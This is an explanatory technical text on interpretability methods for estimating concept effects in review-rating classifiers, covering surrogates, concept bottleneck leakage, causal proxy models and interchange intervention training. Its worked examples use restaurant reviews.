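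Missing concepts matter when something in the text affects the target but has no label. In one pair of edited reviews, a worker changed "hated" to "loved" in a one-sentence review of an afternoon at the restaurant Shorebreak. The majority label for ambiance went from negative to unknown, and the readers' rating rose from one star to five. On average, this label change raises readers' ratings by only 0.91 stars. General enthusiasm is not among the four concepts, so a surrogate restricted to labels cannot distinguish this edit from one that only removes a complaint about the decor.

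The labels also leave out degree. Readers gave two stars to a review that called the food "average" and the service terrible, and three stars after a worker edited it to make the food above average. Another review, which described flavourless, rubbery pasta and a 45-minute wait, rose from one star to three when the food was changed to good. Most annotators labelled the food negative in both originals. If the other three labels also match, the S-Learner must predict the same effect for both reviews.

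Comparing the S-Learner with the label-matched review gives a rough idea of how much the additive rule matters. Both methods use the same predicted labels and lack the same concepts, but the matched review is run through the target model itself. For a two-class BERT classifier, the matched review's L2 distance is 0.19, compared with 0.31 for the S-Learner. With five classes, the S-Learner has the lower distance, 0.74 compared with 0.81. A two-class model is often nearly certain, so a concept change tends to flip its answer or leave it almost unchanged, and an additive regression may smooth over such jumps. With five classes, the accidental differences between two diners' reviews probably add more error than the regression does. The comparison is imperfect because the matched review also benefits from subtracting the real $N(x)$.

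An analyst could use the benchmark's human labels to better separate the sources of error. Giving these labels to the regression would remove the classifier's mistakes. Replacing the regression with a table of average outputs for the 81 label combinations would then remove the additive rule. Apart from noise in rows with few examples, any remaining error would come from information that the labels leave out.

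### Putting a symbolic formula in the encoder's place

Surrogates can be symbolic and still keep every word of a text. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, studied recurrent networks made up of an encoder, which compresses a sequence into one list of numbers, and a decoder, which produces an output from that list. They approximated the encoder with a formula. It treats each element of a sequence as a filler, such as the digit 7, in a role, such as "third from the left". Fillers and roles have their own vectors, $f_i$ and $r_i$, and the formula combines them as

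$$\hat E = M\,\text{flatten}\Bigl(\sum_i r_i \otimes f_i\Bigr)$$

The tensor product $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Flattening turns this grid of products into a list, and the matrix $M$ maps the list to a vector the same size as the encoder's output. Training adjusts $M$ and the vectors until $\hat E$ is close to that output.

A close approximation can still lose a detail that the decoder needs. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced the encoder with the formula, left the decoder unchanged, and measured how often the combined network still produced the right output, which they call substitution accuracy.

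They first tested networks that reproduce sequences of up to six digits. For a network that processes digits from left to right, roles that count positions from both ends gave a substitution accuracy above 0.99. Counting only from the left gave 0.87, counting only from the right gave 0.11, and ignoring position gave 0.00. When the task was to reverse the sequence, counting from the right gave 0.99 and counting from the left gave 0.06. When the task was to sort the digits, ignoring position gave 0.89. The network's internal format therefore depended on what the task required.

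Sentence encoders trained on natural language showed much less structure. McCoy and colleagues trained classifiers on the original encodings of four such models, then measured how often the predictions stayed the same when the formula's encodings replaced the originals. For an encoder of film-review sentiment, average agreement over three tasks was 0.81 with a formula that ignored word order and 0.83 with the best structured formula. Word order mattered more in a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Agreement for one tree-based encoder was 0.58 when the formula ignored word order and 0.76 when it used each word's position in the sentence's grammatical tree.

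This method requires a human guess about the roles. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, trained a network to find the roles instead. The model they studied translated commands such as "jump opposite left" into basic actions, here two left turns and a jump, and got 98.47 percent of test commands right. Learned roles gave a substitution accuracy of 94.83 percent, while the best of six hand-made schemes reached 44 percent. Soulos and colleagues then wrote a symbolic algorithm for assigning the roles that matched the learned assignments on 98.7 percent of test commands. One role occurred only with the word "and", which joins two commands.

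They also tested individual parts of the formula. They took the encoding of "jump opposite left", subtracted the vector for "opposite" in its role, added the one for "around", and checked whether the decoder now produced the actions for "jump around left". Accuracy stayed high even after several successive replacements. This comes close to measuring a concept effect. Unlike with restaurant reviews, the counterfactual is never missing, because the rules of the command language define exactly what the edited command and its correct output are.

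Neither method is easy to apply to the review classifiers. The symbols are words and positions, so an analyst would still have to connect them to concepts such as food or service. Soulos and colleagues found little evidence of compositional structure in the same four sentence encoders. They did not apply their method to Transformers, the family that includes BERT, because the method needs exactly one vector per sentence and a Transformer uses a variable number.

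### A causal model as the surrogate

The S-Learner treats the four restaurant concepts as separate inputs. Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *DiConStruct*, let concepts affect one another by distilling a classifier into a structural causal model. A neural network computes an outside factor $u_k$ for each concept from the input, and each concept's value then follows from that factor and from the concept's causes:

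$$\hat c_k = \sigma\Bigl(b_k + \sigma^{-1}(u_k) + \sum_{j \to k} w_{jk}\,\sigma^{-1}(\hat c_j)\Bigr)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\sigma^{-1}$ reverses it. The sum covers every concept $j$ with an arrow into $k$. The classifier's score has a similar equation without an outside factor. Training penalises wrong concept values, differences from the classifier's score and, in some variants, statistical dependence between the outside factors.

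To estimate a concept's effect, the analyst keeps the outside factors, removes the arrows into that concept, sets its value and recomputes the score. Moreira and colleagues call the result a total effect, but they also describe holding the other concepts' predicted values fixed at this step. If those include concepts downstream of the one being set, the calculation gives the direct effect instead.

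They tested the method on two classifiers, one for recognising warblers in bird photographs and one for detecting fraud in online payments. They measured fidelity as 100 percent minus the average absolute difference between the surrogate's score and the classifier's. With fixed weights, as in the equation above, the best graphs reached 94.3 percent fidelity on birds and 96.6 percent on fraud. A plain neural network trained only to copy the classifier's scores did slightly better, reaching 96.3 percent on birds and 97.9 percent on fraud.

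A variant whose weights vary with the input reached 98.8 and 99.3 percent, but it computes those weights partly from the classifier's score. Much of its fidelity may therefore come from using the output it is meant to predict as an input. When the analyst changes a concept, the weights still depend on the score for the unchanged input.

Even high fidelity would not validate the causal claims, because fidelity and concept accuracy both concern actual inputs and neither compares a predicted effect with a measured one. Algorithms inferred the causal graphs from data, except for a trivial graph with no arrows between concepts. The method also assumes that the listed concepts fully account for the classifier's behaviour, which Moreira and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. Missing concepts would be a problem for this surrogate, as they are for the S-Learner.

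### Building the concepts into the predictor

A concept bottleneck model removes the need for a separate surrogate by making its own predictions through concepts:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

In a concept bottleneck model, the encoder $g$ predicts the concepts, and the final part $f$ predicts the answer from them. The S-Learner has the same structure, but its final part learns to imitate another model. Building concepts into a model can reduce its accuracy. In experiments by Moreira and colleagues, at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, an ordinary network found 79 percent of the warblers and a concept bottleneck model found 67 percent.

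Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train such a model. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, $g$ comes first and $f$ learns from its predictions. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

$$\lambda L_{\text{concepts}} + L_{\text{answer}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of getting the concepts right. Joint training gives $g$ a reason to put more into its concept scores than the concepts themselves.

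Suppose a model predicts a restaurant's rating from concept scores, one of which is the probability that the service was good. Scores of 0.81 and 0.93 both mean "good", so the model could give expensive restaurants the lower score and cheap ones the higher score. The predicted rating could then depend on price, although price is not one of the concepts. This passing of extra information through concept scores is called leakage. An analyst who sets the service score to 0 also erases the information about price, so the change in the predicted rating no longer measures the effect of service alone.

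Parisini and colleagues demonstrate leakage with a model that predicts two yes-or-no concepts and then whether at least one of them is present. When they gave concept accuracy little weight ($\lambda = 0.01$), the score for one concept strongly indicated the final answer and the value of the other concept. They measure leakage with mutual information, $I$, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage from the answer into concept $i$ occurs when

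$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

meaning that the predicted concept contains more information about the answer than the true concept does. A similar score compares pairs of concepts.

The causes they identify include an incomplete list of concepts and a final part that is too simple for the task. The S-Learner has the same problems. If price matters but isn't on the list, or if service matters only when the food is good, a surrogate restricted to hard labels makes visible errors. A bottleneck with continuous scores can correct these errors by encoding price or the quality of the food in its service score. This improves its predictions, but the score then no longer measures service alone.

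*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that leakage can be hard to detect because it need not reduce accuracy. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a direct test, in which researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. A model that predicts through the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10 percent on a standard ten-class image dataset. A bottleneck trained without human concept labels leaked strongly because its final part used continuous concept scores.

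A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores for four designs, one of which scored 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for the standard bottleneck. That design predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores don't need to contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

Rounding every concept score to yes or no prevents most leakage. Parisini and colleagues say that independently trained models with rounded scores cannot leak by definition, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) finds that some weaker leakage remains. Training may explain the difference, because an encoder trained jointly with the final predictor could still change which cases it labels "yes".

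Recent concept bottleneck models for text use language models to supply the concepts or to predict from them. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes Text Bottleneck Models, in which GPT-4 labels the concepts and a linear predictor uses those labels to classify the text. This requires several queries per text, which limited the tests to 250 texts per dataset. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) uses adjectives as the concepts for recognising hate speech, because a language model can score them and people can check them. *Chat-CBM* (2025) replaces the final predictor with a language model that receives the concepts as words. This prevents leakage through the scores, but the model performs worse when important concepts are missing. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) arranges the concepts in a causal graph, as DiConStruct does, and automates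 the choice of concepts and the search for causal links between them. Its predictions about interventions still depend on whether the graph is correct.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth keeping. In practice, concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model confined to them will be less accurate. With suitable training, a leaky model can remain accurate and improve when a person corrects its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also points out that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions.

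That defence concerns whether correcting concepts improves the answers. A surrogate that explains an existing classifier must change its output by as much as the classifier does when one concept changes, even when the classifier's answer is wrong. A leaky model can become more accurate when its concepts are corrected and still fail this test, if replacing its service score also removes information about price that the score contained.

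## Training a neural proxy on pairs of texts

A causal proxy model takes the whole review as its input, so it does not have to reduce the text to four labels. Wu and colleagues build the proxy, $P$, by copying the target model, $N$, including its weights, so the two models initially give identical scores to every text. They then train the copy to predict how the target's output would change if one concept were different, while keeping the target's weights frozen.

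Wu and colleagues developed two kinds of proxy. Both start from this copy, train on the same texts and use the same loss for imitating the target. The input-token proxy receives a requested concept change as an extra token at the end of the review, while the hidden-state proxy receives it when part of its hidden state is replaced.

### Human edits and other diners' reviews

Both proxies train on pairs of texts, each made up of a review $x$ and an approximate counterfactual $\tilde x$. Wu and colleagues compare two sources of pairs.

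The first source of pairs is the crowdworkers' edits. Wu and colleagues form 19,684 pairs from the 11,728 texts in the inclusive training set, counting each pair in both directions. The lobster review followed by its "terrible lobster" version is an example of the food becoming bad, and the reverse order is an example of it becoming good. The total is slightly more than twice the 9,768 strict edit pairs in the whole benchmark, so the criterion for training pairs was apparently a little looser.

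The second source of pairs is existing reviews, which need no editing. For each review, Wu and colleagues look for others that differ from it in exactly one concept label. They use only the 1,755 texts of the exclusive training set and obtain 74,574 pairs, an average of 42 per text. They also add null-effect pairs, in which both texts are the same review, to teach the proxy to leave its output unchanged when the request changes nothing.

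Sampled pairs take little effort to collect, but the two texts differ in far more than one concept. The table compares a human edit of the lobster review with an invented review that the sampling rule would accept for the same change.

| | Text | Food | Ambiance | Service | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | + | + | − | unknown |
| Human edit | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | − | + | − | unknown |
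| Sampled review | Pretty room. My steak was dry, and the waiter argued when I sent it back. Never again! | − | + | − | unknown |

The sampled review differs from the original in its food label, as intended. But it also now describes the decor as just "pretty", reports worse behaviour by the waiter, and condemns the whole restaurant in its last two words. If the target gives this review one star, the proxy learns to attribute the entire drop to the food.

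Real sampled pairs have the same problem. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the service label changes from unknown to positive. The first review calls the restaurant "a terrible place for lunch or dinner" despite its excellent food, while the second ends with "Would recommend this restaurant and will return."

Averaging over many pairs cancels some of these accidental differences but also removes detail. Because the sampling rule chooses a partner only by its labels, the ideal prediction under this training is roughly the target's average output on all reviews with the requested labels. Two reviews with the same labels would get the same prediction, however different their wording. These averages form the table of 81 label combinations that could replace the S-Learner's regression. A real proxy need not reach this ideal, because it starts as a copy of the target and trains for a limited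 time. Human edits don't impose the same limit, since an edited review usually keeps much of the original's wording and detail.

Another possible disadvantage of sampled pairs is that the proxy could learn excess confidence from the target. The target was trained on the same 1,755 texts, and neural networks are often more confident on their training texts than on new ones.

### The imitation loss

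The first part of the training keeps the proxy close to the target on texts as written:

$$L_{\text{imitation}} = \text{CE}_S\bigl(N(x),\, P(x)\bigr)$$

$\text{CE}_S$ is the smoothed cross-entropy, the distillation loss of Hinton and colleagues, which flattens the two models' rows with a temperature and then compares them. Wu and colleagues set the temperature to 2, which amounts to taking the square root of every probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For the lobster review, the invented target output from the first section changes as follows.

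| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Flattening makes four stars less than five times as likely as one star, down from 22.5 times. This matters for concept effects because changing a concept can turn an unlikely rating into a likely one.

Hinton and colleagues recommend adding a second, smaller loss for matching the correct labels, which makes the copy more accurate. The imitation loss has no such term because a proxy meant to explain the target should reproduce its errors, such as giving a furious review four stars.

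### One new token for each concept change

The input-token proxy has a new token for every combination of a concept and a value, such as "food ← negative" or "noise ← unknown", so four concepts with three values each require twelve tokens. The network represents each new token, like any other, as a list of numbers. These numbers start out random, and training then adjusts them.

To train the proxy on a pair, Wu and colleagues append the token $t_{C \leftarrow c'}$ to the original review. The proxy has to predict the target's output on the other text in the pair, which it doesn't receive:

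$$L_{\text{token}} = \text{CE}_S\bigl(N(\tilde x),\, P(x;\, t_{C \leftarrow c'})\bigr)$$

The full loss gives this counterfactual part three times the weight of the imitation part:

$$L = 1 \cdot L_{\text{imitation}} + 3 \cdot L_{\text{token}}$$

The network's architecture stays the same because the request is part of the input. *Causal-Proxy-Model* (Ecosyste.ms, 2022), a copy of the notes published with the code, describes the training as ordinary fine-tuning.

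Separate tokens for "negative" and "unknown" also let the proxy distinguish bad food from unmentioned food, which CausaLM and nullspace projection cannot do.

### A training step on the lobster review

In the pair where the excellent lobster becomes terrible, the frozen target processes both texts and produces a row of scores for each. The proxy processes only the original, once unchanged and once with the token "food ← negative" added at the end.

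Suppose this is the first step and the random token has not yet affected the proxy's output. Without the token, the proxy matches the target exactly, so the imitation loss is already as low as it can be. With the token, the proxy still gives the scores for excellent lobster, although it should now give those for terrible lobster. Hinton and colleagues derive how strongly the loss responds to each raw score $z_i$ of the copy:

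$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}(q_i - p_i)$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, $q$ is the proxy's flattened row and $p$ is the target's. A negative value means that raising the score would reduce the loss. For this pair, the values at temperature 2 are:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, original text with token | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
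| Target, edited text | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Slope of the loss | −0.07 | −0.09 | +0.01 | +0.10 | +0.06 |

Training therefore raises the scores for one and two stars and lowers those for four and five stars. The loss weight triples this correction, which passes back through all the layers and adjusts both the proxy's weights and the numbers that represent the token. Each step combines the corrections from a batch of 128 examples.

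The proxy uses the same weights with and without a token, so these corrections can also change its output on the plain review. The imitation loss counteracts this by penalizing differences between that output and the target's.

Training runs for at most 30 passes through the data. Every 50 steps, Wu and colleagues measure the proxy's cosine distance on the development set, a separate part of the benchmark used for tuning, and stop early if it no longer improves. The pairs in that set are human edits, so even a proxy trained only on sampled pairs relies on human edits to determine when to stop. Someone without human edits would need another stopping rule. Cosine distance is also a questionable guide, since even the random-review baseline scores 0.53 for BERT.

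### Computing an effect for a new review

For a new review, the edited version doesn't exist. The analyst appends the token, runs the proxy, and subtracts the target's output on the plain review:

$$\hat e = P(x;\, t_{C \leftarrow c'}) - N(x)$$

Suppose a trained proxy takes the lobster review with "food ← negative" and gives scores of 0.16, 0.40, 0.30, 0.11 and 0.03 for one to five stars. The predicted effect is then +0.14, +0.32, 0.00, −0.34 and −0.12, a fall of 1.18 stars. The true fall in this invented example is 1.36 stars, and the L2 distance between the predicted and true effects is 0.09.

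The true effect is $e = N(\tilde x) - N(x)$, so $N(x)$ cancels when the two effects are compared:

$$e - \hat e = N(\tilde x) - P(x;\, t_{C \leftarrow c'})$$

The L2 distance therefore measures how far the proxy's output with the token is from the target's output on the edited text. The counterfactual loss trains the proxy to bring these two outputs closer together, whereas the S-Learner is not trained on the task the benchmark tests.

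The formula does not include $P(x)$, the proxy's output without a token, so an analyst who only wants to explain the target never uses it. For that analyst, the imitation loss matters only because it affects the shared weights. The loss becomes essential if the proxy is to replace the target.

### Why extra training text is not enough

If Wu and colleagues had used the edited reviews only as additional texts for the imitation loss, the proxy would have learned nothing from them. It starts as an exact copy of the target, so its outputs already match the target's on every text, and the loss would have nothing to correct. When given the sentence "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", the copy produces the same rating as the target. But it can't predict that rating from the original review and an untrained token, because it hasn't learned which edit the token represents.

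The counterfactual loss trains the proxy to predict the target's output for a text the proxy is not given. To do this well, the proxy has to use the content of the review it is given. "Food ← negative" should change the output a lot if the review praises the lobster, and little or not at all if the review already complains about it. A proxy that ignored the review and learned only an average output for each token would still have a high loss.

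Extra text can help a surrogate that doesn't start as a copy of the classifier. Edited reviews separate concepts that usually occur together, so even as ordinary training examples they can reveal when a surrogate responds to the wrong concept. But they made little difference for the S-Learner.

More direct evidence comes from the hidden-state proxy. When Wu and colleagues removed its counterfactual loss and kept the rest of the training, its L2 distance for BERT rose from 0.45 to 0.79.

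### What the method requires

An analyst first needs a list of concepts and pairs of texts that differ in one concept. For human edits, the instruction to the crowdworker already states which concept changes and how. Abraham and colleagues paid 25 cents per edit, so the roughly 10,000 edits in the training set cost about $2,500 before any labelling. Sampled pairs avoid this expense, but every review needs labels for all four concepts. The trained input-token proxy needs no labels for a new review, whereas the S-Learner has to predict all four.

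The analyst also needs the target's full row of scores for every training text. Because the target is frozen, the analyst can run it once per text and store the results. Explaining a new review takes one more run of the target, and the analyst can reuse that output for every concept change.

Each target model needs its own proxy. Wu and colleagues explained four types of model with two kinds of proxy and two sources of pairs, and averaged each result over three training runs, which comes to 48 proxies. Gat and colleagues call needing a separate explainer for each model "a major disadvantage". A developer choosing between ten classifiers would have to train ten proxies, and another whenever a classifier changed. The text pairs can be reused because they do not depend on the target.

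The method as implemented needs the target's weights, because the proxy starts as a copy of the target. Wu and colleagues call the target a black box, and both losses use only its output scores. In principle, the proxy could start from a different pretrained model and learn to imitate the target. But all the proxies they trained started from the target's weights, so their results don't show how much less accurate such a proxy would be.

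A related experiment suggests that starting the proxy as a copy of the model helps. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes models trained to predict whether replacing part of a language model's hidden states would change its answer, for example from France to Italy after "Paris is the capital of". The best predictor for Qwen3-8B was Qwen3-8B itself. But a proxy that only has to predict responses to changed texts, rather than to changed hidden states, may depend less on having the same weights.

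### Models behind an interface

Many companies let outsiders query a language model but keep its weights private. An analyst who uses such a model to rate reviews cannot copy it and often cannot obtain its scores. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23 percent of the interfaces it could reach returned the logarithms of the model's probabilities, and those returned only some of them. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Google provides them for the 20 most likely tokens, OpenAI has stopped providing them for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never provided them. Google may have narrowed its support. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported getting no probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

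Twenty probabilities would usually be enough for star ratings, because if the model answers with a single digit, the digits from 1 to 5 will probably be among its 20 most likely tokens. The analyst can then rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. If the model returns no probabilities, the analyst could ask for the same rating many times and count the answers. With 100 answers per text, an estimated probability of 0.45 would have a standard error of about 0.05, and covering the 11,728 training texts would take almost 1.2 million queries.

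An analyst can also explain an open model in place of the closed one, without training it to imitate anything. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) proposes this to save money. The analyst uses small open models in place of an expensive one, changing parts of the input and recording how the output changes. A statistical test first checks whether the resulting explanations are faithful to the expensive model. An analyst could screen a causal proxy in a similar way by measuring its effect error on a few hundred edited pairs, which requires the closed model's scores on those texts but not its weights.

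## Storing each concept in chosen hidden units

The input-token proxy can process a request such as "food ← negative" anywhere in its network, so an analyst cannot point to the part that represents the food, even when its prediction is right. Wu and colleagues designed the hidden-state proxy to reserve a group of hidden units (the individual numbers in a hidden state) for each concept. An analyst changes the food by overwriting the food units with the values they take when the proxy processes another review.

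### Swapping part of a computation

An interchange intervention overwrites hidden units with their values from another input. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose an analyst suspects it adds the first two numbers, stores their sum in one hidden unit, and then adds the third. For the input 1, 3, 5, the stored sum would be 4 and the output 9. For 4, 5, 6, the stored sum would be 9 and the output 15. The analyst runs the network on 1, 3, 5 but overwrites the unit with its value from 4, 5, 6. If the suspicion is right, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14.

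In general, an interchange intervention needs a base input $x$, a source input $s$ and a set of hidden units $H$. The expression

$$N_{H \leftarrow H_s}(x)$$

stands for the network's output on $x$ when the units $H$ have the values they would take on $s$. Nullspace projection also changes a hidden state, but it can only delete information. A swap inserts values that the network computes for a real text, so it can turn good food into bad food as well as into unmentioned food.

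Finding the right units in an existing network is difficult because any subset of its hidden units could be the one that stores the sum. Researchers who are free to train the network can instead choose the units first and teach the network to use them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, call this interchange intervention training. They write down a symbolic model $C$ of the task, match one of its variables $V$ to the units $H$, and make the same swap in both models. The network learns to give the output that the symbolic model gives:

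$$L = \sum_{x,\,s} \text{Loss}\bigl(C_{V \leftarrow V_s}(x),\; N_{H \leftarrow H_s}(x)\bigr)$$

Their smallest example is a network that decides whether two inputs are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden units:

$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.50\,x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. It is correct for all four input combinations, because the sum exceeds 1 only when both inputs are true, in which case it is 1.05. The symbolic model stores each input and checks whether both are true, so $h_1$ should represent the first input and $h_2$ the second.

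Suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and $h_1$ is swapped. The symbolic model gets "true" from both the source and the base, so it answers "true". The network gets 0.45 from the source and 0.50 from the base, for a total of 0.95, so it answers "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, although the network answers every ordinary input correctly. A single training step on this pair raises the two main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and makes smaller adjustments elsewhere, after which all 32 swaps give the right answer.

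No ordinary input produces the combination of 0.45 and 0.50. Swaps can put a network into states that it never reaches on ordinary inputs, and the later layers may handle these states badly unless they are trained on them, as they are in swap training. Swap training also corrects the layers before the swap, both for how they process the base and for how they process the source.

If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the symbolic model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that matching swaps in the two models always have matching results. Geiger and colleagues prove this by noting that the loss is a sum of terms that cannot be negative, so if the total is zero, every term is zero and every pair of outputs agrees. In larger networks, training can cover only a sample of the pairs and rarely brings the loss to zero.

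### Reading digits through a pointer

One of the larger experiments by Geiger and colleagues uses grids of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer to the correct answer, which is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. The training grids never have a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at the bottom right. The experiment tests whether the network can still read those digits in those positions.

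The symbolic model has one variable for each of the four digits. Geiger and colleagues matched each variable to the quarter of an early layer in an image network that lies above the corresponding quarter of the picture. They also allowed swaps between positions, so the values computed for a top-left digit could replace those for a top-right one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the test grids, first for ordinary inputs and then after swaps.

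| Training | Ordinary inputs | After swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00 | 20.60 |
| Standard, plus predicting each digit from its quarter | 0.00 | 20.50 |
| Swaps within the same position only | 0.09 | 16.88 |
| Swaps within and between positions | 93.93 | 94.85 |
| Swaps within and between positions, plus predicting each digit | 96.01 | 96.64 |
| Rearranged pictures, no swaps of hidden units | 90.90 | 92.00 |

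Training the network to make each digit predictable from its quarter did nothing on its own, but it helped slightly when combined with swaps. The hidden-state proxy shows the same pattern.

Swaps within the same position failed, which suggests that much of the gain came from new combinations of digits. When both grids come from the training set, a same-position swap can never put a 2 at the top right. Swaps between positions can do this, as can cutting up the pictures and rearranging their quarters. Rearranging the quarters worked nearly as well as swapping between positions, without changing any hidden units.

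A language experiment in the same paper shows more clearly that extra data can teach a network the right answers without determining where it stores the information behind them. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge how two sentences are related, using a symbolic model that first compares the sentences' verb phrases. Training on extra sentence pairs with exchanged verb phrases was enough for near-perfect answers. But this network often gave the wrong output when the researchers swapped the values of the hidden units meant to hold the result of the comparison. With swap training, accuracy was close to 100 percent both on ordinary answers and after swaps, when the units were in layer 6 or later.

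### Four slices of one token's state

Restaurant reviews have no symbolic model that could supply the correct output after a swap, so Wu and colleagues use the frozen target model's output on the edited review. The rest of the procedure is the same as in interchange intervention training.

BERT puts a special token at the start of every text, and the rating classifier uses that token's final state. In each of BERT's 12 layers, every token has a state of 768 numbers. Wu and colleagues divide the start token's state in layer 10 into four slices of 192 numbers, one each for food, service, ambiance and noise. For RoBERTa, they use layer 8. For GPT-2, they use the last token's state in layer 12. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole review. For the LSTM, the slices are 64 numbers wide and come from a single list of 300 numbers that represents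 the whole text.

For the training pair that changes the lobster from excellent to terrible, the proxy needs a source text, which can be any training review with a negative food label. An invented example is "The soup was cold, but our waitress could not have been kinder." This review qualifies even though its wording and its opinion of the service differ from those of the lobster review.

The proxy first processes the soup review up to layer 10, where the 192 numbers in the food slice are recorded for the swap. It then processes the lobster review up to the same layer. The numbers from the soup review replace the lobster review's food slice, while the other three slices and the states of all other tokens stay as they are. Layers 11 and 12 and the classifier turn this mixture into a row of five scores. Meanwhile, the frozen target processes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter",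 and the loss compares the two rows:

$$L_{\text{swap}} = \text{CE}_S\bigl(N(\tilde x),\; P_{H^C \leftarrow H^C_s}(x)\bigr)$$

Here $H^C$ is the slice for concept $C$, and $H^C_s$ contains its values on the source text. The correction passes back through the processing of both reviews, changing how the proxy encodes bad food in the slice when it processes the soup review and how it combines that slice with the rest of the lobster review.

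An auxiliary loss trains a small nonlinear classifier, $M$, to predict each concept's label from its slice:

$$L_{\text{label}} = \sum_i \text{CE}\bigl(M(H^{C_i}_x),\, c_i\bigr)$$

This classifier resembles a probe, with the difference that its errors also adjust the proxy. The full loss adds the imitation loss on unchanged reviews and gives the swap three times the weight of the other two parts:

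$$L = 1 \cdot L_{\text{imitation}} + 1 \cdot L_{\text{label}} + 3 \cdot L_{\text{swap}}$$

To explain a new review, the analyst picks a source text with the requested value from the training set, makes the swap, and subtracts the target's output on the new review:

$$\hat e = P_{H^C \leftarrow H^C_s}(x) - N(x)$$

Only the source review needs labels. Its slice does not depend on the new review, so an analyst could compute it once and store it. A stored list of 192 numbers from a review that criticizes the food would work much like the input-token proxy's "food ← negative" token, except that each source text provides a slightly different list.

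### Why the food ends up in the food slice

Suppose the lobster review appears in two training pairs, one that makes the food bad and one that removes the opinion on the food. The target gives the two edited texts different scores, so the proxy has to produce different outputs from the same review. The two computations differ only in the content of the food slice, because the proxy receives no token or other description of the requested edit. The proxy can therefore match both scores only if its early layers write the source's food value into that slice and its later layers use it.

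The swap loss also discourages the proxy from storing other information in a concept's slice. If the soup review's food slice contained its praise of the waitress, the swap would bring good service into the lobster review, where the waiter should stay rude. If the lobster review's own food slice contained its praise of the decor, the swap would erase that praise. In both cases the output would move away from the target's and the loss would rise. Wu and colleagues note that this signal would be purest if the source differed from the review in every other concept, but they do not require this when choosing sources.

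The proxy's loss never reaches its minimum, so it is too strong to say, as they do, that the proxy is "forced to store all causally relevant information" about a concept in its slice. The swap leaves the states of the other tokens in place, including those for "Excellent lobster", and layers 11 and 12 can still draw on them. Training penalises the proxy when this old praise affects the output, but may not remove the influence completely.

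*InterpBench* (2024) describes a "strict" variant of interchange intervention training that addresses this problem by also swapping units outside the chosen ones and penalising any effect on the output. This method produced a collection of small transformers with known internal structure for testing explanation methods. The main 16 answered every validation example correctly under both kinds of swap. The hidden-state proxy's loss has no such penalty, so it does not require information about the food to pass through the food slice alone.

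Another difficulty is that the source review is chosen by its label, so how bad its food is does not predict how bad the food is in the edited review. Here the source describes cold soup and the edited review describes terrible lobster, but another source with the same label might describe food poisoning. The swap loss therefore trains the proxy to treat all bad-food slices alike, while the imitation loss trains it to distinguish cold soup from food poisoning in unchanged reviews. The proxy might reduce both losses by storing such details outside the slice, where a swap would not remove them. This possibility is inferred from the form of the two losses, and nobody has checked whether it happens.

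### Which part of the loss does the work

Wu and colleagues removed one part of the loss at a time and measured how well the resulting proxies predicted the effects of concept changes. The table shows the results for BERT with human edits as training pairs. The last column gives F1 (higher is better) for predicting star ratings from unchanged reviews.

| Variant | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference | F1 |
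|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proxy | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Without the label loss | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Without the swap loss | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Exact copy of the target, no training | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

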